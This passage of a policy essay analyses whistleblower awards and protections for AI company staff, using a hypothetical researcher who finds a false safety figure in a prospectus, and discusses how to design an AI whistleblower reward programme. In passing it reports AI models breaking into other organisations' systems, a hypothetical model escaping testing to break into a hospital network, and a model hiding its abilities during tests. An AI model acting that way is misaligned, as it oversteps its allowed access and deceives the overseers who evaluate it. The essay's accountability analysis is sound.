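A percentage award is a share of the money collected in sanctions. If an employee's company has broken no law, that amount (*M* in the earlier formula) is zero, so she receives nothing even if her share rises from 10 to 30 percent or to 90 percent, and her career still suffers just as much.

Launching a product over an employee's objections is not in itself an offence. In January 2026, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. She might win compensation if she could prove retaliation, but her warning alone gave no agency grounds for a fine.

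An employee who reports a broken promise may also have no claim to an award. For example, the government cannot fine a company for ignoring the voluntary safety accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, so there is no award for reporting it. A commitment becomes enforceable if the company puts it in the safety protocol that it publishes under SB 53, because California can fine the company for not following the protocol. If the company falsely tells investors that it is keeping the commitment, the SEC may have a fraud case, and the employee may have a claim to an award.

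The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, including about AI, but it does not pay for tips. An employee who reports a false claim about a model's safety could therefore earn millions if the claim misled investors in a prospectus, but nothing if it appeared only on the product's home page.

The legality of some conduct remains unclear for years while courts decide. Bullock and Arnold use the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Judges eventually ruled against it, but successors with slightly different technology won in the lower courts until the Supreme Court reversed those rulings in 2005. An employee at one of these companies could not have known for years whether she was reporting an offence. Retaliation law can protect her if she reasonably believed she was, but she can't receive an award until someone has paid a sanction.

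### What is new after a company publishes its own account

In 2026 several developers, including OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face, published accounts of how their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. These accounts help the public, but they leave whistleblowers with less new information that could earn an award.

An employee who only confirms a published account is unlikely to receive an award, whether she reports to the SEC or the Justice Department or files a qui tam suit, because she adds no new information.

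More basically, the intrusion may not be an offence by the company. Federal computer crime law generally punishes people who break into systems knowingly or intentionally. If nobody at the company meant its model to leave the test, prosecutors may have no crime to charge, and so no money from which to pay an award. An employee might then earn nothing, even for reporting the intrusion before anyone else knew of it.

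An engineer probably has the best chance of an award if she knows what executives knew or what the company told investors, rather than only how the model behaved. Suppose a developer's safety team warns executives in March about a weakness that could let a model get out. In April, while raising money, the company tells investors that its testers found no way for a model to do so. In May, a model uses that weakness to break into a hospital's network, and in June the company announces the break-in and says nobody had foreseen it. An engineer who has the March message could show that executives had been warned before the company made either statement.

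By June the break-in is already known, but the message isn't. It suggests that executives knowingly told investors something false, which is a securities violation. If the company had made the same false statement to a federal agency buying the model, she might also have a qui tam suit. If it had made no such statement to anyone, the message would show only that executives had ignored good advice. That could help the hospital sue the company, but no programme would pay her for it.

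Other facts could also pass the test. An engineer might know of a second intrusion that the company left out, or that it found the first one weeks earlier than it claimed. Or she might have seen managers remove the worst findings from a report before sending it to a government customer. Technical logs, however detailed, usually show only what the model did, so they are less promising unless they contradict something the company told investors or officials.

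She would have little time to report, because a published incident attracts investigators. She could lose the award if they obtained the March message from the company, or asked her about it, before she volunteered it. If she had already reported the matter internally, the lookback might protect her claim, but only for 120 days after that report.

Employees have little left to report for an award if the company has published a full and accurate account of an incident. A misleading account, however, is a new, dated false statement, and the engineers who investigated the incident are best able to recognise it as false.

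## What an employee has to decide, step by step

Freya, a hypothetical safety researcher, works for a publicly traded AI developer. On 8 February 2027, she reads in the prospectus for a new sale of shares that the company's latest model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing. The rate in her team's log is 91 percent, so the model failed nine times as often as the company told investors. She also has a message showing that an executive received the log a week before the company published the 99 percent figure. A large customer will sign a contract only if the rate is at least 98 percent, so the difference affects revenue.

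Freya is in the United States on a visa that her employer sponsors, and about half of her pay comes in shares.

### A false figure and a weak safeguard

The false figure Freya found probably violates securities law, and it is the only one of her two findings that could earn her an award. The weak safeguard is a danger, but reporting it alone might not even bring her under California's SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law's protection for safety reports starts at a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

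How Freya describes the problem may also determine how her company handles it. Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), for example, investigators interview people and gather documents when someone reports misconduct such as fraud. When someone reports an AI safety concern, compliance staff check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which OpenAI does not treat as a formal investigation. If Freya wrote only that the model was unsafe, compliance staff might find that executives had considered the risk and close the matter without checking the prospectus. She should therefore begin her report with the false number and the page it appears on.

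She should also choose the channel carefully. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, which makes sense for technical disagreements. But a remark in a launch meeting probably would not start the SEC's 120-day lookback, and it might not protect her from retaliation. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, warn that some states do not consistently protect what people say as part of their job. Because finding faults is a safety researcher's job, an employer could argue that she was only doing her work.

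Before she reports anything, Freya should look for an innocent explanation. The 99 percent figure might come from a later version of the model or an easier set of requests. She can check this in the files she normally uses, without searching anyone else's.

The SEC's programme fits her case best, because the company misled investors. If it had also given the figure to a federal agency that bought the model, she might have a qui tam suit as well.

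### Seeing a lawyer before anyone else

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff, advises them to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even internally. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) suggests that the lawyer check which laws apply, how to keep records safely and whether the employee's equity agreement lets the company take shares back. AIWI also helps people find lawyers who work for free. The company's own lawyers can't fill this role because they have to act in the company's interest.

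Freya might prefer to ask a friend at an outside safety organisation first whether the gap between the two numbers matters. This could be riskier than she expects. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

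OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about why they lost their jobs. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", without specifying what information or how. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Balesni says he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Koch runs AIWI, so he is not a neutral observer. Twenty House Democrats called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal.

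An outside safety group is a poor first place for Freya to report. It is not an authority, so telling it does not start the SEC's lookback. OpenAI's policy promises to protect staff who report to regulators, law enforcement or legislators, and outside researchers are none of these. She can get a technical opinion more safely through a service such as AIWI's Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information.

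### What a contract can forbid

Freya's lawyer will want to read everything she has signed. AI companies' contracts came under scrutiny in May 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his equity by refusing to sign one, which would have bound him for life.

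Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, retreated from the threat to take back stock options, and according to The Information, the company has since removed the policy.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about a different restriction. They wrote that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays a Washington Post report. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar reports to regulators. It published its first whistleblowing policy that October, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

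The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The rule says nobody may impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The main exception is for information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. If an employee contacts SEC staff, they may also talk to her without asking her company's lawyers for consent.

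A company can break the rule by accident. Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC’s Whistleblower Rule?*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the rule does not require intent to impede, so a clause left over from an old template could be enough. In 2023 the SEC settled with five companies over their employment agreements or practices, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies*. The rule says that "no person" may impede reports to the SEC, so it also covers private companies such as OpenAI.

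Rule 21F-17 would not have helped Kokotajlo much, because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public and the rule protects only communication with the SEC. It also doesn't provide compensation to an employee whose contract breaks it. But breaking the rule is itself a securities violation, so someone who reports an unlawful agreement to the SEC could in principle earn an award if the sanction exceeds $1 million.

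The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still pending in Congress, would stop an employer from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the SEC's rule. This would fill a gap, because an employee who believes a non-disclosure clause is valid may never report, and so may never learn that it can't be enforced.

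### Copying documents

Freya has no general right to take her employer's documents. When employees have copied files to prove misconduct, American courts have usually considered whether they came across the files in their normal work, how closely the files related to the misconduct, how many they copied and who received the copies. Copying one log for a lawyer is much easier to defend than downloading a whole research folder.

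The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects an employee from liability under trade secret law if she gives a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Act does not excuse breaking into files to get the secret.

Under the SEC's rule, as published in the eCFR, the agency also generally will not count information towards an award if it came from confidential communications with lawyers, or if Freya obtained it in a way that a US court finds criminal. If the executive's message were part of a request for legal advice, she might be unable to use it.

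Being allowed to open a file does not necessarily mean that Freya may use it. Wang says that she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. OpenAI's policy lists taking documents outside its IT system as a form of theft, "unless protected by law". Freya should ask her lawyer before copying anything. She can still write down the titles, dates and locations of the log and the message, so that the SEC can demand both from the company. She should not delete anything or use a work computer to contact her lawyer.

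### Whether to report inside first

One executive at Freya's company already knows the true figure. AIWI suggests asking how likely senior managers are to be unaware of the problem, because a report is more useful to people who don't yet know. If the executive acted alone, the board may be grateful to hear from Freya before more investors buy shares. If the whole leadership approved the false figure, her report would mainly warn them.

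Internal warnings about danger don't always work either. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

AIWI reports that in 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented, the whistleblower had reported internally first. Whether this means internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation depends on how many whistleblowers report internally first. Those who do would face about six times the risk of the rest if they make up 75 percent of all whistleblowers, but no extra risk if they make up 95 percent. Some difference is likely, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a confidential tip to the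 SEC that it doesn't know about.

A company's published policy gives Freya some idea of what to expect. OpenAI's makes these promises:

- **Anonymity.** Staff can report through an Integrity Line, and compliance can reply without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify them.
- **Feedback.** For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For safety concerns, it promises only to say when the review has ended.
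- **Retaliation.** OpenAI forbids it, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone, and may dismiss people who retaliate. Staff can go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

Announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that revealing trade secrets remains prohibited, subject to the right to make protected disclosures.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI describes it as covering breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing powerful models. In the October 2024 version of those rules, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to notify the officer responsible for the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned that officer, but it set no deadline for a reply. Anthropic has revised the rules since, so the details may have changed. A false figure in a prospectus is not obviously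 a breach of a scaling policy, so an Anthropic employee in Freya's position would probably need to use the company's ordinary compliance channel.

SB 53 adds a legal minimum at both companies, including monthly updates on the safety reports it covers. In January 2026, AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention these updates or give staff a way to appeal an outcome. AIWI still judged the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's, though xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published one at that time.

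The promises may also be hard to enforce. Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any lawful reason. AIWI warns that an internal policy does not usually change this. If OpenAI broke its promise of an update after 30 days, the employee would probably have no claim. Freya has to rely on the law for protection that a court will enforce.

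### The 120 days

Freya gives her company a chance by reporting to its compliance office on 1 March (day 0). Her colleague Gus, who has seen the same log but tells nobody at the company, sends a tip to the SEC on day 50. In this timeline, her company makes the same promises about feedback as OpenAI does.

| Day | Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −21 | 8 February | Freya compares the prospectus with the log |
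| −14 | 15 February | She sees a lawyer |
| 0 | 1 March | She reports the false figure to compliance in writing and keeps proof of the date |
| 2 | 3 March | Compliance acknowledges her report |
| 30 | 31 March | The company owes her an update, and she decides whether to keep waiting |
| 50 | 20 April | Gus sends his tip to the SEC |
| 106 | 15 June | Her own deadline for sending a tip, two weeks early in case of problems |
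| 120 | 29 June | Last day on which the lookback applies |
| 121 | 30 June | A tip sent from now on counts from the day she sends it |

If Freya files on 15 June, the SEC will treat her information as if it had arrived on 1 March, seven weeks before Gus's. If she files on 30 June, her information will count as arriving ten weeks after his, and she will have to show that it adds something material.

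The earlier date does not guarantee her an award. She also has to show that her information led to the SEC's success, which could be hard if staff opened the case because of Gus's tip and had most of the evidence by June. The executive's message would help, because Gus has only the log. If investigators call her in May, before she has filed, they may decide that she did not come forward voluntarily.

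Waiting also weakens her protection. Suppose the company dismisses her on 9 April, before she has told the SEC. She can complain to the Labor Department under Sarbanes-Oxley until 6 October, but she can't claim double back pay under Dodd-Frank because she hadn't sent the SEC a tip before she was dismissed. Her lawyer will probably advise her to tell the SEC and the company on the same day, unless she has good reason to trust the company and cares more about getting the problem fixed quietly than about her own position.

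Freya's job could also limit her eligibility for an award. The SEC limits awards to employees "whose principal duties involve compliance or internal audit", and a company might argue that testing models against its safety rules is compliance work. That argument is stronger now that California can fine large developers that don't follow their published safety protocols. Freya could answer that she mainly does research and has no responsibility for what the company tells investors. No published ruling appears to settle the point.

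If the SEC did treat her as compliance staff, she would normally have to wait until 29 June to file, which is also the last day of the lookback. She might avoid the wait by arguing that a prompt report was necessary to prevent substantial harm to investors, since the company is about to sell them shares based on a false figure. A cautious lawyer might file early on that basis and resubmit the tip on 29 June in case the SEC rejects the argument.

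### The same case under stricter rules

Suppose the company also gave the false figure to a federal agency that bought the model. Freya's internal report does not give her priority over later filers under the False Claims Act, so if Gus files a sealed suit on day 50, it could block hers without her knowing. Her lawyer should therefore file as soon as the complaint describes the fraud in enough detail, and should advise her on what she can tell her company while her suit is sealed.

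Suing first need not harm her SEC claim, because the SEC's lookback also covers information given to other federal authorities. If she voluntarily gives her evidence to the Justice Department on 1 March, she can keep that date at the SEC by sending the evidence there by 29 June. When both programmes apply, she should therefore follow the order that suits the False Claims Act.

NHTSA's car-safety programme would apply only if Freya's company supplied the car industry, for instance with driving software, and had hidden a safety defect. She would then normally have to report internally first, but NHTSA rejected proposals for a waiting period after the internal report. According to LexBlog, NHTSA reasoned that a manufacturer can fix a problem just as quickly when the agency knows about it.

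| Programme | Order that keeps Freya's place | If Gus reports on day 50 while she waits |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Company on day 0, SEC by day 120 | She keeps the date of 1 March if she files by 29 June |
| False Claims Act | Lawsuit first | His suit blocks hers while it is pending |
| NHTSA | Company first, agency the same day | She gets nothing for facts he has already submitted |

### Staying anonymous in a small team

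Freya can send her tip to the SEC anonymously through her lawyer, though she will have to identify herself before the agency pays her. The contents of the tip may still reveal who she is. If only five people work on refusal tests, and only Freya and one other received the executive's message, a report that quotes the message narrows the suspects to two.

She could make her internal report harder to trace by reporting only the log and giving the message only to the SEC. But the lookback requires her to send the SEC "the same information" that she gave her company, so she might keep the March date for the log and lose it for the message, which is her best evidence.

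Reporting anonymously inside the company can also make retaliation harder to prove. If Freya's manager cuts her off from projects in April, he can say he didn't know she had complained, and she would then need evidence that he had guessed. Someone who reports anonymously should at least keep the case number and a copy of the report, so that she can later show that she made it and when.

### Shares and visas

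Dismissal costs AI staff more than it costs most employees. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Freya earns the same, half in cash and half in shares. If she lost a year's pay and had a 10 percent chance of receiving 20 percent of the money collected, the SEC would have to collect about $28 million for her expected award to cover the loss.

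A successful retaliation claim could repay her, but the amount is uncertain. Double back pay on the cash alone would be $557,000 for the year, which is what she lost. If the court also counted her shares, she would receive over $1.1 million. Ganz and Koch think employees can probably recover lost equity. Gitau and colleagues call the law on unvested shares unsettled and want Congress to mention equity explicitly.

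Freya's report could also lower the value of the shares she owns. If she has $2 million in shares and the news cuts the price by 10 percent, she loses $200,000. She can't avoid this by selling first, because trading on information that investors don't yet have would be insider trading.

Her visa makes the risk of dismissal more urgent. If she loses her job, she may have to find a new sponsor quickly or leave the country, while a retaliation case can take years. Ganz and Koch point out that this may make it difficult to bring a claim at all, and they propose a temporary right to stay for whistleblowers with a reasonable case. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not currently include such a right. Freya should speak to an immigration lawyer before 1 March. Leaving the United States would not by itself disqualify her from an award, since the SEC also pays whistleblowers who live abroad.

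### Outside evaluators

Suppose Freya worked instead for a nonprofit that tests the company's models before release. She might see the same gap between the log and the prospectus, but the company would not be her employer. Gitau and colleagues explain that many evaluators test models under unpaid partnerships, so the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers employees and independent contractors, does not protect them.

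The company could not dismiss her, but it could cut off the nonprofit's access to its models. Her own employer might then dismiss her to save the partnership. Gitau and colleagues suggest extending protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and making companies liable if they use such an agreement to punish an evaluator.

An outside evaluator could still earn an award, because the SEC does not require whistleblowers to be employees. If she is paid, she is more likely to fall under the limits on awards to compliance staff, which also cover outside firms, but she may have Sarbanes-Oxley protection against retaliation. An unpaid evaluator probably has a better claim to an award but less protection.

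## Designing a reward programme for AI developers

Under today's rules, Freya could earn millions for reporting a false figure in a prospectus but nothing for reporting a dangerous model. A programme written for AI developers could reward the second kind of report too. Its designers would have to decide which reports to pay for, where the money comes from, who shares it and how quickly people must report.

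### Existing proposals

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group.

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and 27 percent had a financial one. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, depending on how cases with unclear records are counted. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanction, as the SEC does, or more if the sanctions are too small to provide enough incentive.

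The count of motives is weak evidence of how well awards work, because hardly anyone in the sample could have received one. Beri and Baker found four people who used a process that might have led to a payment. One of them, John Barnett of Boeing, had filed a retaliation complaint, which can bring compensation for losses but not an award.

The paper also acknowledges that its lists contain only famous people whose reports succeeded. They omit people who kept quiet because nobody offered an award, who are the people an award is meant to persuade. Retaliation may be overrepresented, since a dismissal makes a better news story. The sample is small, and even if it were representative, financial motives in 8 of 30 cases would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 46 percent. Thirteen of the cases concerned government bodies, where there is usually no company to fine.

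The sample therefore shows what whistleblowers can go through, but not what percentage to pay them. For the percentage, Beri and Baker rely on an economic model by Yehonatan Givati, in which the best award rises with the offender's gain and the whistleblower's loss. Both are likely to be large at an AI developer.

They know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. Rewards also appear briefly in broader proposals. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan to require government approval of frontier models, includes them to make the rules enforceable. Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* calls for "robust financial incentives" to offset the risk to whistleblowers' careers.

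Most other proposals would protect AI staff without rewarding them for reporting. Ganz and Koch cover seven areas of law in their July 2026 guide, but they neither recommend awards nor explain why not. They don't seem to object in principle. The same month, they co-wrote amendments with Gitau and colleagues that describe early vesting of a whistleblower's shares as a strong incentive to report, comparable to the SEC's awards. Timing may better explain the omission. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Congress typically offers awards only when it passes general standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI.

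Gitau and colleagues propose fines for retaliation of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and Ganz and Koch would ideally pay such penalties to the person harmed. If both protection proposals were adopted, an employee dismissed in retaliation by a developer with $50 billion in revenue could receive up to $500 million. The payment would depend on what the company did to her, not on the value of her information. An employee who expected to lose her job anyway would therefore have a strong reason to make a protected report first.

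### Violations or dangers

A programme that pays only for reports of violations is easier to run. The law sets out in advance what companies must not do, the fine pays for the award, and the agency doesn't have to settle arguments between scientists about what is dangerous.

But staff would still earn nothing for reporting a danger if no law had been broken. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that users could get it to help them make a bioweapon.

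Software companies already pay for reports of dangers that break no law. They offer outsiders "bug bounties" for finding security flaws, and usually pay only the first person to report each one. Bug bounties work because an engineer can often reproduce the flaw quickly. A claim that a model might deceive its operators next year is much harder to check. If a programme paid for such claims, researchers who had lost an argument inside the company could seek a reward for continuing it outside.

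A legislature could narrow the gap by making more conduct illegal. Luskin wants the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover reports that a company has ignored its internal safety protocols. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) propose protecting reports of broken public commitments. If companies were also fined for breaking these protocols or commitments, the fines could fund awards. But companies would then have a reason to promise less, or to write protocols too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

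Another option is to require developers to send serious test results to a regulator. An employee could then earn an award by showing that her company had withheld a result, which is easier than proving that the model is dangerous. But a company that sent every result could still legally release a dangerous model.

### What the money is based on

When a reward is a percentage of a fine, its value depends on how large a fine the law allows. The table applies the SEC's rates to three possible fines and compares the awards with $557,000, the median yearly pay that Anthropic's engineers report. The first fine is the maximum under California's SB 53. The second is the penalty of up to 15 percent of computing costs that an early version of New York's RAISE Act allowed, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The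 third uses the EU's rate of 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

| Basis of the fine | Fine | Award at 10 to 30 percent | Award in years of median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 15 percent of $1 billion in computing costs | $150 million | $15 million to $45 million | 27 to 81 |
| 3 percent of $50 billion in revenue | $1.5 billion | $150 million to $450 million | 269 to 808 |

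An engineer would therefore receive less than seven months' pay under one law and several centuries' pay under another, even though the percentages are the same. If her report had a 10 percent chance of success, her expected award would be at most $30,000 in the first case and at least $15 million in the third.

A fine based on revenue is the best way to deter a large company, which could treat $1 million as a minor expense. But some developers raise billions from investors before they earn much revenue. A developer with $20 million in revenue would owe at most $600,000, and an employee who reported the developer could receive at most $180,000.

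Computing costs are a better measure of such a company, because it has to spend heavily to train a powerful model even if it has no customers. But a company that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would face a smaller fine. A law could set the fine at whichever of the two figures is higher. It could also set a minimum fine. This is safer than topping up small awards from public funds, because an award larger than the fine would encourage people to stage offences.

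### A percentage, a fixed sum or lost equity

A reward set as a percentage of the fine adjusts to the case without anyone estimating what the information was worth. It also gives a whistleblower a reason to keep helping investigators, since better evidence may increase the fine. But when fines are very large, it can also attract people with no inside knowledge. Schneier on Security's *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* compares the SEC's bounties to tax farming, the old practice of letting private collectors profit from the taxes they gathered, and warns that abuse will grow when bounty hunters use AI. Someone hoping for $150 million could have an AI system search every document a developer publishes for inconsistencies and report hundreds of them to the agency.

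A cap on awards would limit unnecessary spending. Suppose an engineer risks two years' pay and $2 million in shares, about $3.1 million in total. She needs an award of about $15.6 million to break even if her chance of success is one in five, and $31 million if it is one in ten. An award capped at around $30 million would therefore still persuade most engineers, and most of a $450 million award would be wasted. If awards are 20 percent of the fine, they would reach the cap at a fine of $150 million, after which the engineer would have no financial reason to wait for a larger fine.

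The argument against a cap is that it may give the executives who know most too little reason to report. A founder with $200 million in shares will not risk them for a small chance of $30 million. But an award large enough to persuade him might be too large for any legislature to accept. Beri and Baker warn that companies could cite a very generous programme to argue against other rules, such as compulsory audits. They suggest starting with a more modest programme and gradually widening the range of laws it covers.

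Fixed sums are easier to understand and can cover dangers that bring no fine. The agency could announce that it will pay, say, $2 million for evidence of a serious danger. It could also pay within months, without waiting for a court to impose a sanction and for the company to pay it. However, the agency would need a budget, and it would have to decide which reports were worth $2 million. People would dispute those decisions.

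Replacing lost equity would match the payment to what the employee gives up. If she has $1.5 million in shares due to vest over the next three years, they could all vest on the day the agency accepts her report. She might still be unable to sell them. Sayidali and colleagues note that employees of private AI companies often have to wait for a sale organised by the company, so the law would need to force the company to buy the shares or let her sell them elsewhere. An outside evaluator has no shares and would receive nothing, while a long-serving executive would receive a very large award for the same information. Equity replacement therefore works better as a remedy for retaliation than as the whole award.

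### Who can share an award

Paying only the first reporter may be enough when a single document proves a lie, but evidence about a model is often split among several people. One engineer may know that the model failed a test, another that the company had switched off a monitoring system, and a third that an executive knew about both. Wilson and colleagues found this problem at Boeing, where whistleblowers had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another, so none could describe the company's negligence as a whole. A shared award suits this kind of evidence better than one that goes only to the first reporter. The programme could also treat people who report together as having reported at the same time, so that nobody loses her place by looking for a partner.

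Sharing the reward among reporters encourages people to join a case that is already strong. The agency can limit this by paying later reporters only for facts that lead it to act differently, for example by opening a second investigation or withdrawing a model from use.

Excluding people from awards is riskier at an AI developer than at a bank. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may need smaller awards, because they already have reasons to look for wrongdoing. If a law used this reasoning to exclude everyone whose job is to find faults, it would exclude safety researchers, who are among the best witnesses. It would be safer to exclude only the people who receive reports, such as hotline staff and the company's lawyers.

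Excluding everyone who took part in the misconduct would cause a similar problem. The Justice Department planned to exclude them when it announced its pilot in 2024, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Announces New Whistleblower Rewards Program and Enhanced Focus on AI-Related Risks*. But between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit, and most people who know how a model works helped to build it. A reduced award for minor participants would bring in more evidence, but anyone who planned the misconduct should receive nothing.

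### Would a race silence safety teams?

Safety researchers need to show one another strange results that they don't yet understand. Suppose Hana finds signs that a model is hiding its abilities during tests. If she is right, the first person to report it will receive $10 million. She estimates her chance of receiving the award at 10 percent, so her claim is worth $1 million on average.

Suppose an employee finds a result that could indicate a serious danger or be a harmless error, and the first person to report it would receive $1 million. She wants to ask four colleagues whether she has misread the data. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting the result before she does, her chance of being first falls to 66 percent, and asking them reduces her expected reward by about $340,000. She might investigate alone instead and take longer to learn whether the danger is real.

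Researchers would probably be less secretive than this. Scientists who compete to publish first still talk to their colleagues, most whistleblowers seem to have moral motives, and few research results would lead to an award. Colleagues would also soon stop sharing results with a researcher who kept hiding hers. But the race to report first could do harm even if nobody on the team wanted the money, because managers who feared such a race might let fewer people see test results.

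A lookback can turn the race to report first into a reason to discuss concerns with colleagues. The SEC's lookback probably does not start with a message in a research channel, but an AI programme could count any dated, written warning that the company keeps, including one posted for the whole team. Hana would then protect her place by telling her colleagues, and would have a reason to do so immediately. People might post dozens of vague warnings to reserve a claim, but requiring each warning to identify the model, the test and the result would discourage most of these.

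### Speed, waiting and internal reports

The best argument for valuing fast reporting more at an AI developer than at an ordinary company is that some of the harm may be quick or impossible to reverse. Nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it, and a model that an attacker is using may do most of its damage within days. Losses from an accounting fraud usually grow over time, but a court can order the company to repay some of the money.

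The counterargument is that haste produces false alarms, and that the company may be the only one able to act quickly. It can switch off a model within an hour, while an agency may need weeks to understand the problem. Reporting quickly achieves little if the authority is slow to act. Wilson and colleagues report that the Labor Department spent nearly four years on an investigation triggered by Barnett's case at Boeing.

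A declining award, unlike a race, would give Hana a reason to hurry even if she thought nobody else knew. It might start at $10 million when she first sees the evidence and fall by $50,000 a day until it reaches $5 million after 100 days. Without that lower limit, an employee who had hesitated for a year would get nothing for reporting. The agency would have to establish when Hana first saw the evidence, which may be easier at a company whose systems record who opened each file.

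The right lookback depends on what the employee is reporting. For a false statement about last year's tests, 120 days gives a company time to investigate and correct it. Ganz and Koch cite EU rules that require authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. If a company met the same deadlines, an employee with 120 days would have about a month after receiving feedback to decide what to do. For a danger that could cause harm next week, ten days would be long enough to learn whether the company intends to act.

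Protection against retaliation should last at least as long as the lookback period. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise. An employee who used all of a 120-day lookback would lose that presumption for the last 30 days unless she made another protected report.

Requiring an internal report makes most sense when only the company can stop the harm. Wilson and colleagues add that a company can correct a problem internally without the financial and reputational damage of public disclosure. Paying the same reward whether or not someone reported internally makes most sense when executives already know about the problem and have decided to go ahead. The SEC's approach of encouraging internal reports suits cases in between, where an employee can't tell whether her managers are careless or dishonest.

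For an imminent danger, the programme could require a whistleblower to tell the company and the agency on the same day, much as the car-safety programme allows. The company would hear in time to act and could not hide the report. The whistleblower could report only to the agency if she reasonably believed that the company would destroy evidence.

### Who checks the claim

SEC staff can often judge a tip about invented revenue by reading bank records. To judge a claim about an AI model, an agency needs staff who can rerun the tests and the legal power to demand access to the model. Ganz and Koch list technical expertise as essential even for a whistleblower law that offers no rewards.

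When most reports are wrong, even a small error rate can send most of the awards to the wrong people. Suppose 200 people report dangerous models and 10 are right. If reviewers judge each report correctly 90 percent of the time, they will accept 9 true reports and 19 false ones, so about two-thirds of the awards will go to people who were wrong. If a separate team with the same accuracy checks the 28 accepted reports, about 8 true ones and 2 false ones will remain. The second check is worth having, although it delays payment and rejects about one more true report.

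Beri and Baker argue, following Givati, that false reports matter mainly when they succeed, because a company that expects fines whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey. On this view, an agency can tolerate many bad tips if it has enough staff to reject them. The SEC's whistleblower office is not a good model for staffing, since it has 30 to 50 employees for tens of thousands of tips a year.

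The agency could employ its own experts, who would gain experience but would be expensive to hire away from AI developers. A panel of outside specialists would be cheaper and more up to date, but many specialists have worked for a developer, hold its shares or hope to work there. Beri and Baker also describe the industry as tight-knit, so a panel member might recognise a whistleblower from the test she describes. The agency could remove identifying details and exclude anyone with a financial interest, but in a small field that might leave few people to ask.

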